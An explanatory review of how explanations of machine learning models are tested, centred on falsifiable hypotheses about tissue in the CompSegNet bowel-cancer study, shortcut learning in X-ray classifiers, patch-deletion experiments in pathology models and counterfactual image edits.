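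*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this kind of test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The study found no evidence that the neurons play a causal role in how the model handles the concepts in their descriptions. A good match between a description and a neuron's activations is therefore not enough to show what the model uses the neuron for. The neurons may still play some causal role, since a concept may be spread over many of them.

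Interventions have sometimes worked well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that assessed knee X-rays by first estimating medical concepts that experts had chosen, then basing its assessment on those estimates. When experts corrected these estimates, the assessments improved considerably. But the designers had built the model around the concepts, so nobody had to discover them inside it.

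Lee and colleagues find that interventions in ordinary language models often fail to support a definite claim. Changing one feature may alter several behaviours at once, which leaves its role unclear. The same change may also work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. For example, Kissane and colleagues used chat-formatted text to identify a feature connected with refusing requests, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. This resembles the interpretability illusion, except that an intervention had seemed to confirm the claim.

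Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is responsible. Similarly, more than one circuit, a group of components that researchers think perform a task together, can fit the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues judged four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their opinion, none meets all three standards.

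An intervention can work every time without showing what a component represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Switching it off would have the same effect in either case. The model is relying on a stereotype if the neuron responds to doctors, but following the text if it responds to men. To find out which, a researcher would have to give the model sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

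## How does the falsifiable-explanation framework work, and what did its first test show?

Running a model on new inputs, or changing one of its neurons, produces evidence only about the model. When the input is an image of tissue, a laboratory can also measure the original slice again. *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of explanation on this possibility and tries it out on a network that detects bowel cancer.

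### An explanation as a claim about the sample

The framework starts with an ordinary classifier, a function f that takes a measurement x and returns a label y. It adds a second output, h, which a person can interpret:

**f(x) = (y, h)**

For a tissue classifier, x is an image of the slice, y is "cancer" or "cancer-free", and h could be a heatmap. Schuhmacher and colleagues call the set of possible values of h the I-space. Mosig (2023), in *Theory is Dead! Long Live Theory!*, writes that the "I" can stand for interpretable, intermediate, induced or internal.

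The framework defines an explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the sample from which x came. "The hot areas of the map are tumour" meets the definition, because an experiment on the tissue could refute it. "The hot pixels raised the score most" does not, because it concerns only the image and the network, and a deletion test could refute it without the tissue. People must be able to understand the hypothesis, but the network can stay as complicated as before.

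The framework requires explanations to be hypotheses about the sample because of the problem of induction. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's 2022 announcement of the work, *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions*, gives the example that people cannot conclude that all swans are white, however many white ones they see. A classifier generalises from examples in the same way, and so does anyone who checks its explanation against more images of the same kind. A hypothesis about the sample implies a result for some other measurement, and the actual result can contradict it.

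This argument claims a little too much. Stained slides are examples too, and concluding from 25 of them that the hypothesis holds for the next patient is another generalisation. A second experiment helps because it is unlikely to share the faults of the first, as a distortion in an infrared microscope, for example, cannot affect a dye.

Schuhmacher and colleagues believed their framework was the first to add this kind of hypothesis testing to supervised learning. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had called for falsifiable hypotheses about what happens inside networks. The 2022 framework was new in using hypotheses about the physical sample.

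Neither x nor h has to be an image, and the sample doesn't have to be tissue. In radiology, the sample is the patient, and a hypothesis can predict the result of a further diagnostic procedure. Boge and Mosig imagine a network that draws two maps of a slice of lung, one of tumour and one of tar deposits. If both maps show activity, someone could hypothesise that the patient's cancer came from smoking. A chemical test could show whether the tar is there but not whether it caused this patient's tumour, so it would test only part of the hypothesis.

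### When the label depends on the map alone

The basic definition does not require h to have any connection with y. Suppose a program contains one network that assigns the label by detecting the pen marks pathologists leave on cancerous slides, and another that draws an accurate map of the tumour. The claim that the map's hot areas are tumour would pass every experiment on the tissue but would not explain any of the labels.

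Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that the basic definition lets a model compute h independently of y. They therefore define a stronger form, the intermediary explanation, for models that work in two steps:

**h = f(x), then y = g(h)**

The label now depends only on the map, so the pen-mark program would not qualify. The stronger form also removes one doubt about heatmaps. A method such as Grad-CAM estimates, after training, which parts of the image mattered, and the estimate can be wrong. A model that calculates the label from the map makes this estimate unnecessary. But how the model gets from the image to the map is still unclear, because that step uses a deep network that is as hard to interpret as any other.

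### From infrared image to label

Pathologists normally stain a slice of tissue before they look at it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which make the cell nuclei easy to tell apart from the surrounding tissue. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead examined unstained tissue with an infrared microscope, which measures how strongly each point of the slice absorbs infrared light at 427 wavelengths. These measurements give a chemical fingerprint of each point. The method leaves the slice unaltered, so a laboratory can stain it afterwards. It has also become practical, since imaging an average section of colon, 1.4 by 2 centimetres, now takes about one hour instead of 90.

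A person cannot usefully inspect an image with 427 channels. Boge and Mosig point out that this rules out the usual check, in which an expert looks at the input again to see whether the heatmap makes sense.

The network is called CompSegNet, short for comparative segmentation network. It takes a square patch of the infrared image, 256 pixels or about 1.1 millimetres across. A U-Net, a standard kind of network that turns one image into another of the same size, converts the patch into an activation map with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A final unit, the pooling neuron, averages these values over the pixels that contain tissue and ignores bare glass. It then converts the average, a, into the network's output with a transfer function:

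- **a ÷ α**, if a is at most α
- **1**, if a is between α and α + β
- **(1 − a) ÷ (1 − α − β)**, if a is above α + β

For infrared images, Schuhmacher and colleagues set α to 0.05 and β to 0.9. An average activation of 0.02 then gives 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4. An average of 0.98 gives (1 − 0.98) ÷ (1 − 0.95), which is also 0.4.

| Average activation | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
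| Output | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Training pushes the output towards 1 for cancer patches and towards 0 for cancer-free ones. Before weighting for how common each label is, the penalty for a cancer patch is −log(output). This is 0 when the output is 1, about 0.92 when it is 0.4, and grows without limit as the output approaches 0.

The training data doesn't mark where in a patch the tumour is. If the output always rose with the average activation, the network could most easily get a high output for a cancer patch by marking every pixel as tumour. The falling part of the transfer function prevents this, because a fully marked patch gets an output of 0 and the largest possible penalty.

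The upper limit is a weak constraint by itself, since a map that marks 90% of every cancer patch still gets the full output of 1. Most of the constraint comes from the cancer-free patches, where training penalises every active pixel. These patches contain many kinds of healthy tissue, so a network that marked healthy muscle in the cancer patches would tend to mark it there too and be penalised. The best strategy is therefore to mark structures that occur only in the cancer samples.

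The penalty on individual pixels is essential. Without it, the network could mark the whole of a cancer-free patch and still match the label, because the transfer function gives 0 for a fully marked patch, which is also the correct output for a cancer-free one. When Schuhmacher and colleagues removed the penalty, training showed no sign of converging. The exact limits mattered much less. Across nine combinations of α and β, the best accuracy for each was between 97.2% and 99.2%.

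Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Here the designers wanted a map of the tumour, so they wrote a training objective that favours one. This makes the explanation more likely to be true, but it also means that the experiment tests whether the design worked. An experiment on an ordinary classifier would instead test a guess about what the classifier happened to learn.

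### The experiment

The hypothesis was that activation corresponds to tumour and its associated structures. Schuhmacher and colleagues took 100 samples from patients with bowel cancer and 100 cancer-free samples from a nationwide registry. From each group, they used 50 samples for training, 25 for choosing between versions of the network, and 25 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one set.

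A pathologist chose regions of each infrared image by comparing it with the same slice after staining. Every region from a cancer sample had to contain at least 20% tumour-related tissue. This produced 1,295 training patches, each with a single label.

To map a whole slide, the researchers moved the 256-pixel window across it in overlapping steps and joined the results. They counted a pixel as marked if its activation was above 0.628, and called a slide cancerous if more than 5% of its pixels were marked. On the test slides, the network correctly identified every cancerous slide and 98.2% of the cancer-free ones. The AUROC was 0.999, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

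The second experiment compared the marked areas with stained tissue. A pathologist outlined the tumour-associated regions on the stained test slides, and software aligned the outlines with the infrared images. Across the 25 cancer slides, the Dice score averaged 0.63, with a spread of 0.18. The marked area consistently lay inside the outlined area and covered only part of it.

The 2021 preprint of *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues) reported the comparison for only three slides, so the published figures are more informative. Both the preprint and the journal version also include a comparison on ordinary stained images.

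| | Preprint, 2021 | Journal version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared maps compared with the stain | 3 slides | 25 slides |
| Dice score | Above 0.5 on each slide | 0.63 on average, with a spread of 0.18 |
| Stained images in the separate comparison | 3 | 10 |
| Average Dice score of CompSegNet on these | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average Dice score of relevance propagation on these | 0.54 | 0.55 |

If the spread is a standard deviation, as is usual, some of the 25 slides probably scored below 0.5. The three slides in the preprint may therefore have made the results look slightly better than they were.

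### What a Dice score of 0.63 means here

The hypothesis is that marked tissue is tumour or tumour-associated, and that tumour-associated tissue is marked. The results support the first claim much better than the second.

Suppose the pathologist outlines 100 square millimetres of a slide and the network marks 46 of them and nothing else. The Dice score is then (2 × 46) ÷ (100 + 46), or 0.63. On a slide with the average score, the network therefore missed slightly more than half of the outlined tissue. The experiment refuted the hypothesis in the form Ruhr-Universität Bochum described, which was that activation corresponds "exactly" to the tumour regions.

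Schuhmacher and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall to the tumour outlines. Infrared microscopy requires plastic slides, which make the stained image less clear and the tumour harder to trace. This is plausible, but the training objective may also be responsible. A cancer patch gets the full output once its average activation reaches 0.05, so training does not reward the network for marking the rest of the tumour.

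A similar network for lung scans fits this second explanation. *Weakly supervised segmentation models as explainable radiological classifiers for lung tumour detection* (2023) describes a U-Net trained only on whether an image contains a tumour. The network's label depends on the highest value in its map, so one active point is enough to label an image as containing a tumour. In external testing, 78% of what the network marked was tumour, but the Dice score was only 0.33. Together these averages suggest that it found about a fifth of the tumour. It may well mark so little because a small part of the tumour is enough to get the label right.

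The Dice score alone is also weak evidence that the network can locate a tumour. If the outlined regions covered 46% of the tissue on a slide, a map that marked all the tissue would also score 0.63. The finding that the marks stayed inside the outlines is better evidence, because a map that marked everything would have marked healthy tissue too.

This finding counts against one rival explanation. The cancerous and cancer-free patches came from different people, so the network might have learned a difference between the two groups that affects the whole slice, such as how a hospital had preserved the samples. If so, it would also have marked healthy tissue in the cancer slides.

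The test leaves other explanations possible. The pathologist outlined tumour-associated tissue broadly, including immune cells and connective tissue that contain no tumour cells but do not occur in cancer-free samples. A network that responded mainly to immune cells around the tumour could also have kept its marks inside these outlines. The training objective favours anything found only in the cancer samples, which is close to the pathologist's broad definition, and this made the hypothesis easier to confirm.

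The main text of the journal version gives no score that would have refuted the hypothesis. The preprint describes scores above 0.5 as good agreement, and the journal version describes an average of 0.63 the same way. On one slide, the researchers looked more closely at two outlined regions, including tissue that the network had left unmarked, and plotted the infrared spectra of marked and unmarked areas. Differences between these spectra could help someone form a better hypothesis. But without a score chosen in advance, it is unclear whether unmarked tissue within an outline counts against the hypothesis, the outline or neither.

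### How independent was the stain?

Mosig calls correct answers weak ground truth when they come from people who annotate the data, as they do for everyday photographs, and strong ground truth when they come from a separate experiment, as they do for protein shapes. The stain falls between the two because the dyes gave new information about the tissue, but a pathologist still had to decide where the tumour was.

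The same kind of stain had also guided the choice of training patches, but this is a limited concern because the network received neither the stained images nor any outlines. Its training labels showed only whether each patch, about a millimetre wide, was cancerous or cancer-free. It is therefore unsurprising that the network could find the cancerous parts of a new slide, and much of the overlap with the outlines may come from this coarse success. Training had not used the positions of the marks within a patch, so these were new information.

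The way Schuhmacher and colleagues chose between versions of the network raises a further doubt. They compared the versions on several measures of accuracy, but they also inspected the maps before choosing, and the version they chose did not use the limits that had given the highest accuracy. If they preferred maps that looked right, the chosen network would tend to agree better with a pathologist. However, they set the activation threshold of 0.628 by how well it separated cancerous from cancer-free samples, not by how well it matched the outlines.

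They also proposed cutting out the active areas with a laser and sequencing their DNA, a test that would depend much less on anyone's judgement. If the hypothesis is true, these areas should contain more of the mutations that cells acquire during life than the inactive areas do. If both contain the same number, the hypothesis clearly fails. This experiment requires a precise map, which is one reason they designed the network to mark single pixels rather than whole patches.

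The stain is also an unusual test because pathologists already use it to diagnose bowel cancer. Boge and Mosig value the framework because a hospital can test the explanation for an individual patient whenever someone doubts the result. With this hypothesis and this stain, however, that test would amount to diagnosing the patient in the usual way, making the network's answer unnecessary. It makes more sense to test a limited number of slides and, if the explanation holds, rely on the network for similar ones.

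### The comparison on stained images

Schuhmacher and colleagues also trained a CompSegNet on ordinary stained images, using 100,000 patches from 86 slides. They set both α and β to 0.4 because they expected tumour to fill between 40% and 80% of each cancer patch. They then compared the CompSegNet's maps with those from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a classifier's score back through the network to the pixels. They applied this method to a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, that they had trained on the same patches.

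On ten further images, CompSegNet's average Dice score was 0.66 and relevance propagation's was 0.55. CompSegNet was also slightly better at classifying patches, so requiring the label to come from a map did not reduce accuracy here. However, the two networks have different designs, so the difference in Dice scores may not be due only to how each map was made.

The errors differed from those on the infrared images. In two of the three examples shown in the paper, the network marked too much tissue instead of too little. In the third it missed part of the tumour, possibly because the training patches contained nothing similar.

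Schuhmacher and colleagues say that this was not a second experiment. The pathologist drew the outlines on the same kind of image that the network had received, so the comparison added no new measurement of the tissue. If a harmless structure looks like tumour under this stain, both the pathologist and the network could mark it, and their agreement would hide the mistake. This is the ordinary comparison of a heatmap with an outline. It used the same stain, a similar pathologist's outline and the same score as the infrared experiment, and differed only in what the network was given.

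### What the explanation leaves out

The experiment showed what kind of tissue the active areas contain, but not which features of the infrared spectrum make the U-Net mark them. In their discussion, Schuhmacher and colleagues state that the framework establishes "epistemic transparency", meaning that people can know what the model's output is based on. The evidence better fits their description at the end of the paper, where they call CompSegNet a step towards models that are more interpretable, "although certainly far from fully".

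Boge and Mosig also think the experiment improved understanding of the model but not of cancer. Biologists already knew what a tumour is, and framing the hypothesis and choosing the stain required that knowledge. Boge and Mosig consider a study of caffeine-containing compounds a better example of an explanation that improves understanding of the world outside the model.

Training a model around an explanation provides a way to test the model's individual decisions, but Boge and Mosig wrote in 2024 that it does not guarantee higher accuracy or better results on patients from other hospitals. They restrict the framework to the natural sciences, because people may change their behaviour once they know that someone can predict it.

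### Later uses

Many pathology models already produce the kind of map that the framework needs. A whole-slide scan can contain billions of pixels, so researchers cut it into patches, but they often have only one label for the whole slide. In multiple-instance learning, they train the network on the assumption that a cancerous slide contains at least one tumour patch and a cancer-free slide contains none. The network then scores each patch, which gives a hypothesis that a laboratory could test on the tissue, namely that the high-scoring patches contain tumour.

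When Boge and Mosig reviewed such work in 2024, they found this opportunity "largely unexploited". Researchers had explanations they could test in principle, but had not done so systematically. In one example, researchers had used Grad-CAM on a model for bowel cancer and found that the resulting maps matched known patterns of the immune response to tumours. They could have tested this by staining for particular immune cells, or with other experiments.

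Other groups appear to have made little use of the framework. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built on it conceptually, without another experiment, to list five aspects of interpretability in medical imaging, including the physical attribution of what a model finds. Schirris and colleagues, who also work on bowel cancer, likewise complain that researchers rarely test their explanations further, but their own tests use other parts of the scanned slides.

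Members of the same group later trained a CompSegNet to find amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease (Müller, Röhr and colleagues, 2025, *Label-free Aβ plaque detection in Alzheimer's disease brain tissue using infrared microscopy*). They took infrared images of brain tissue from 16 people with the disease and three without it, then stained the same sections with an antibody that binds to the plaques.

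In tissue from the three test patients with Alzheimer's disease, the antibody showed that an average of 57% of the area the network marked was plaque. Plaques covered about 2% of the tissue, so about 2% of a randomly marked area would have been plaque. This baseline makes the result easier to judge than the Dice score for bowel cancer. The network found dense plaques more reliably than diffuse ones.

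The antibody was less independent of the training than the stain had been in the earlier study. Müller and colleagues used it to label the training patches and to make masks showing which pixels contained plaque, and training penalised activation outside these masks. The network had learned from detailed antibody results, although not from the test patients. This is a sensible way to train a tool for finding plaques without staining, which is how Müller and colleagues present the network, but the study would be a weaker test of an explanation than the bowel cancer experiment.

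They also carried out the kind of laboratory work that Schuhmacher and colleagues had only proposed. They cut the marked plaques out of unstained tissue with a laser and identified the proteins in them. Compared with these, plaques from stained tissue had lost some of their soluble proteins. The same technique could test a map by comparing the proteins in its active and inactive areas. Because staining removes some proteins, it should come last when several experiments use the same slice.

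## Have tests overturned explanations of medical models?

The designers of CompSegNet, the network that detects bowel cancer, built it around the explanation they later tested. Most medical models have no such explanation, but if a model labels X-rays accurately, people tend to assume that it responds to signs of disease. That assumption is also an explanation, and tests have refuted it more than once.

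### X-ray models that relied on shortcuts

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

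The likely reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUROC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital to make its predictions, but this result doesn't show that it did.

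Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but dividing the cases differently between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each, a network trained on the set had an AUROC of 0.739 on the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641. A network that responded only to signs of pneumonia should not have improved at the two training hospitals while getting worse in Indiana.

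In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Like the developers of several published models, they took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from scientific papers and websites, and X-rays of patients without it from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted the markers for left and right, which differed in style between the two sources.

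DeGrave and colleagues tested this clue by swapping the markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. A pasted patch might change the output because it looks odd, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative one as much.

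Patients' shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive X-rays. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose again. These edits show that the markers and shoulders could change the model's answer, but they don't show how much of its accuracy came from each.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. The difference in patients' position also appeared in the second data set, so a model that relied on it could have kept some of its accuracy there.

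### An explanation of a bowel cancer risk model

Schirris and colleagues tested a more detailed explanation of a model that uses a stained slide to estimate the risk to a patient with bowel cancer. The model uses multiple-instance learning, which needs only one label for each slide. It turns each patch of the slide into a list of features, gives each patch a weight called attention, and calculates the risk from the weighted average of the features.

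The model's developers had analysed which tissue features went with high and low scores, and Schirris and colleagues turned those results into an explanation. A patch should score higher if it contains fast-growing tumour, tumour that has lost the structure of normal tissue, tumour invading fat, or an aggressive-looking border between the tumour and its surroundings. It should score lower if it contains better-organised tumour or organised groups of immune cells.

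They built a slide viewer that scores any patch the user selects. Each patch is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, and they looked for places where shifting it slightly would bring in one of these features. For each feature, they published the scores at three overlapping positions.

| What entered the window | Predicted change in the score | Observed change | Elsewhere on the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
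| Healthy glands | Fall | Rise | Glands often received very high scores |
| Lymphocytes, a type of immune cell | Fall | Rise | Many areas with lymphocytes received low scores, but not all |
| Fat cells mixed with tumour cells | Rise | Rise | Highly consistent |

The explanation fails most clearly on healthy glands. If it concerned only how organised the tumour is, it would leave out these glands, which often produce very high scores. The model's attention may give them little weight on most slides, but they could raise a patient's estimated risk on a slide that contains little tumour.

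The lymphocyte result shows that lymphocytes do not always lower the score, though they may still usually do so. Schirris and colleagues chose the places themselves and did not report how often each prediction failed. Some of the changes may also be due to tissue leaving the window.

### Predicting the score from the explanation

Schirris and colleagues compared whole explanations using a method much like the prediction tests for language models. They chose 132 patches by hand from 15 slides. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, first described the tissue in each patch. It then used its description and one of four explanations to predict whether the risk model's score was high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The researchers combined these four levels into high and low for the analysis.

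The deliberately irrelevant explanation was that camels raise the score and cows lower it. The coarse explanation was that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it, and the inverted explanation was the reverse. The fourth was the detailed explanation from the developers' analyses. The table gives the AUROC for each explanation on all the patches, then on patches with increasingly extreme scores.

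| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 patches | 29 most extreme patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Inverted | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Coarse | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Detailed | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The test could clearly distinguish a sensible explanation from an irrelevant or inverted one, but not the detailed explanation from the coarse one. Schirris and colleagues suggest this happened because their analysis sorted the scores only into high and low. When fat cells mixed with tumour entered the window, the score rose from 6 to 11, but 6 already counted as high. The coarse explanation predicts a high score for both patches because both contain tumour, so knowing about the fat does not improve the prediction.

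The small number of patches is another reason to be cautious about the difference between 0.77 and 0.79. Once GPT-4o's four levels are merged into two, the AUROC is the average of the share of high-scoring patches that GPT-4o called high and the share of low-scoring patches that it called low. About 21 of the 29 extreme patches had high scores, so getting one more of these right would raise the AUROC by about 0.02, the whole difference. The inverted explanation also shows how noisy the figures are. It contains the same information as the coarse explanation, which scored 0.77, but reversing its predictions would give an AUROC of 0.89.

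GPT-4o may also have missed details in the tissue that the longer explanation depends on. Researchers could repeat the test with the much stronger models now available, and on thousands of patches, because it needs no labels from pathologists. To find out whether the details help, they would need to ask for the score itself, or at least keep the four levels.

### Removing and adding real tissue

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes HIPPO, a method that tests multiple-instance learning models by deleting patches from a slide or adding patches from another slide, instead of sliding a window. Many of these models treat a slide as an unordered collection of patches, so these changes don't leave a hole or seam that the model has never processed before.

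They applied it to six models that detect whether breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Each model used a different foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images, to turn patches into features. The test set had 129 slides, and pathologists had outlined the tumour on the 49 that contained any. A model that responds to tumour should classify those 49 slides as negative once the tumour is removed, and a healthy slide as positive once tumour is added.

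The most accurate model, based on a foundation model called UNI, classified all 129 slides correctly. After the researchers deleted every patch that touched the outlined tumour, it still classified 27% of the 49 tumour slides as positive. Deleting another millimetre or so of tissue around the tumour reduced this to 12%. The model therefore relied partly on tissue near the tumour. Tumours can change the tissue around them, so this may be a real sign of cancer, but a doctor told that "the model detects tumour cells" would not expect the model to use it.

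The researchers then added a single tumour patch, 0.128 millimetres wide, to each of the 80 healthy slides. The UNI model missed it on 33 slides. Three other models, including the least accurate of the six, detected it on all 80. However, this experiment used only one tumour patch. When the researchers added varying amounts of tumour from many slides, the UNI model was the most sensitive and the least accurate model was the least sensitive.

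Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also planted a shortcut to see whether an attention map would reveal it. They added a blue square, like a pathologist's pen mark, to every cancer-free slide and trained a new model on the altered slides. The model classified the test slides perfectly, but it relied on the blue square, and deleting the tumour did not change its predictions. Its attention map still highlighted the tumour, so anyone using the map would have wrongly concluded that the model was detecting tumour.

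Attention was also misleading in models that nobody had tampered with. To test a model that predicts survival from melanoma, a skin cancer, the researchers deleted the 1% of patches with the most attention from 67 high-risk slides. If these patches were the reason the predicted risk was high, deleting them should have lowered it, but it rose on 30 of the slides.

In one case, an attention map did suggest the right explanation for an error. One of the six breast cancer models had missed the tumour on a slide, and its attention was concentrated on fat. When the researchers deleted the fat, the model detected the tumour. But adding the same fat to other slides on which models had correctly detected cancer caused a miss in only 11 of 209 attempts across five models. The fat explained the error on the first slide, but it would be a poor general explanation of why these models miss tumours.

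Some explanations have held up when tested. Doctors know that patients with breast cancer or melanoma tend to do better if lymphocytes have entered the tumour. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added patches with lymphocytes from low-risk slides to high-risk ones. The average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20 for breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 for melanoma. Deleting such patches from low-risk slides raised the predicted risk, but only from 0.002 to 0.005 for breast cancer, so other features were keeping it low.

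Lymphocytes lowered the score in these experiments, but they had not done so consistently in the bowel cancer model. An explanation that is true of one model may be false of another, even when both predict outcomes for cancer patients. The melanoma model also ranked patients by survival only slightly better than chance (0.557, where 0.5 is guessing), which makes its result less useful.

*Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* used HIPPO to test models that predict a genetic score for the risk of recurrence. The score is based on genes active in the tumour, so the researchers hypothesised that the tumour regions were both necessary and sufficient for the models to predict a high risk. They deleted either the tumour patches or all the others, and the results supported both parts of the hypothesis.

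HIPPO experiments use only patches of real tissue, but Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that the altered slides may not be biologically plausible. To imitate a treatment that multiplies a patient's lymphocytes, they copied the lymphocyte patches up to 100 times, which no treatment would do to a tumour. Their method also cannot change one feature within a patch, such as the shape of the nuclei, without changing the rest.

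### Generating altered tissue

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, alter the tissue within a patch by generating a new image. Their system, MoPaDi, is based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the patch into 512 numbers, which the classifier uses to make its prediction.
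2. The software calculates which changes to these numbers would most increase the score for a different class.
3. It changes the numbers in that direction by a chosen amount.
4. The diffusion model turns the new numbers back into an image, keeping as much of the original as possible.

Pathologists then compare the two images. For example, Žigutytė and colleagues trained a classifier to detect microsatellite instability, a build-up of genetic errors, in bowel cancer. When they altered images to make the classifier more likely to detect instability, glands disappeared, the tumour grew in solid sheets, and mucus and immune cells increased. Pathologists already associate all these features with instability.

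The classifier usually gives the edited images the intended label, and did so for 98.8% of them in a test on two types of lung cancer. This is weak evidence for any explanation, because the software chooses edits to change the classifier's answer, and the researchers had strengthened the edits until most succeeded. It is more informative to look at which features changed. Some of the edited lung images kept features typical of the original cancer type after the classifier changed its answer, which suggests that it gives these features less weight than a pathologist would.

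An edit also changes many features at once. In the bowel cancer images, the colours often changed along with the tissue, so the classifier might have been responding to how a hospital stains its slides. Žigutytė and colleagues tested this by giving the original tissue the colours of the edited image, and the edited tissue the colours of the original. Across 108 patients, the full edit raised the classifier's raw score for instability by a median of 8.9. The change in tissue structure accounted for a median of 7.4, and the change in stain for 1.1.

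This result counts against the explanation that the classifier relies mainly on stain. Žigutytė and colleagues treat it as supporting evidence rather than proof, because the software that transfers colours cannot perfectly separate colour from structure. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.73, and 0.67 on frozen tissue from other patients. They therefore regard its counterfactual images as a way to inspect what the classifier learned, not as evidence about the biology of the instability.

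Four raters, three of them qualified pathologists, judged whether 150 real and 150 generated patches looked real. They mistook 41.7% of the generated patches for real ones. An image that looks real can still be biologically wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edits can break biological constraints, such as those on the shape of nuclei or the organisation of tissue, and that experts need to review the edits.

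*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of editing from single patches to whole slides. The software selects a pattern that is common in the target class, such as crowded and irregular glands, and edits the patches that receive the most attention so that they show this pattern. Editing about 50 patches per slide raised the average predicted probability of the target class from about 0.02 to 0.72.

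Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two judging each case, and did not know which method had produced which image. They rated SCALE's image the most plausible in 55 of 60 judgements, and in 58 of 60 they judged that the edited image fitted the target class better than the original. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the competing images came from two cruder editing methods, one of which left visible seams. The pathologists did not have to tell SCALE's images from real tissue.

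Unlike MoPaDi, SCALE does not calculate its edits from the classifier's sensitivities, so an edit could fail to change the prediction. Qin and colleagues note that if an edit changes the tissue convincingly but not the prediction, the model may not be using a feature that pathologists use. If the prediction changes without a sensible change in the tissue, the model may be relying on a shortcut. Their experiments did not overturn any explanation, because the predictions generally moved in the intended direction.

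Both readings assume that the software made the requested change. *CPathOGen* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers first confirm that the generated images look realistic and show the requested change, then measure the effect on the model's prediction.

Even a realistic edit can leave it unclear why a feature is useful to the model. Mucus and immune cells may accompany microsatellite instability or other genetic changes that often occur in the same tumours. Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* reports on a 2026 study by Dawood and colleagues, who examined models that predict such molecular features from tissue images. The models were often less accurate when the usual correlations between these molecular features were absent. The researchers concluded that the models cannot yet replace molecular tests, though they may help doctors decide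 which patients to test first.

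## Have explanations of models led to findings that experiments confirmed?

The experiments on X-ray and tissue models tested claims about what a model responds to, but some researchers also hope to learn about the disease. If a model has picked up a pattern that nobody had noticed, they could use an explanation of the model to decide where to look in a patient, a cell or a molecule. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes some writers who expect explanation methods to uncover real but unknown biomedical relationships, and others who reply that doctors have reasoned from plausible mechanisms before and been wrong.

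A finding from a model's explanation counts as a discovery only if evidence from outside the data used to build the model supports it. The explanation must also have contributed to the finding, since an accurate model can lead to a discovery without anyone knowing what its predictions depend on.

### Heatmaps that matched a known mechanism

Models that predict microsatellite instability from stained slides of bowel cancer are accurate and come with heatmaps, so they might seem a promising source of discoveries. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies in which such models detected 90% of the tumours with the instability and correctly ruled it out in 86% of those without it.

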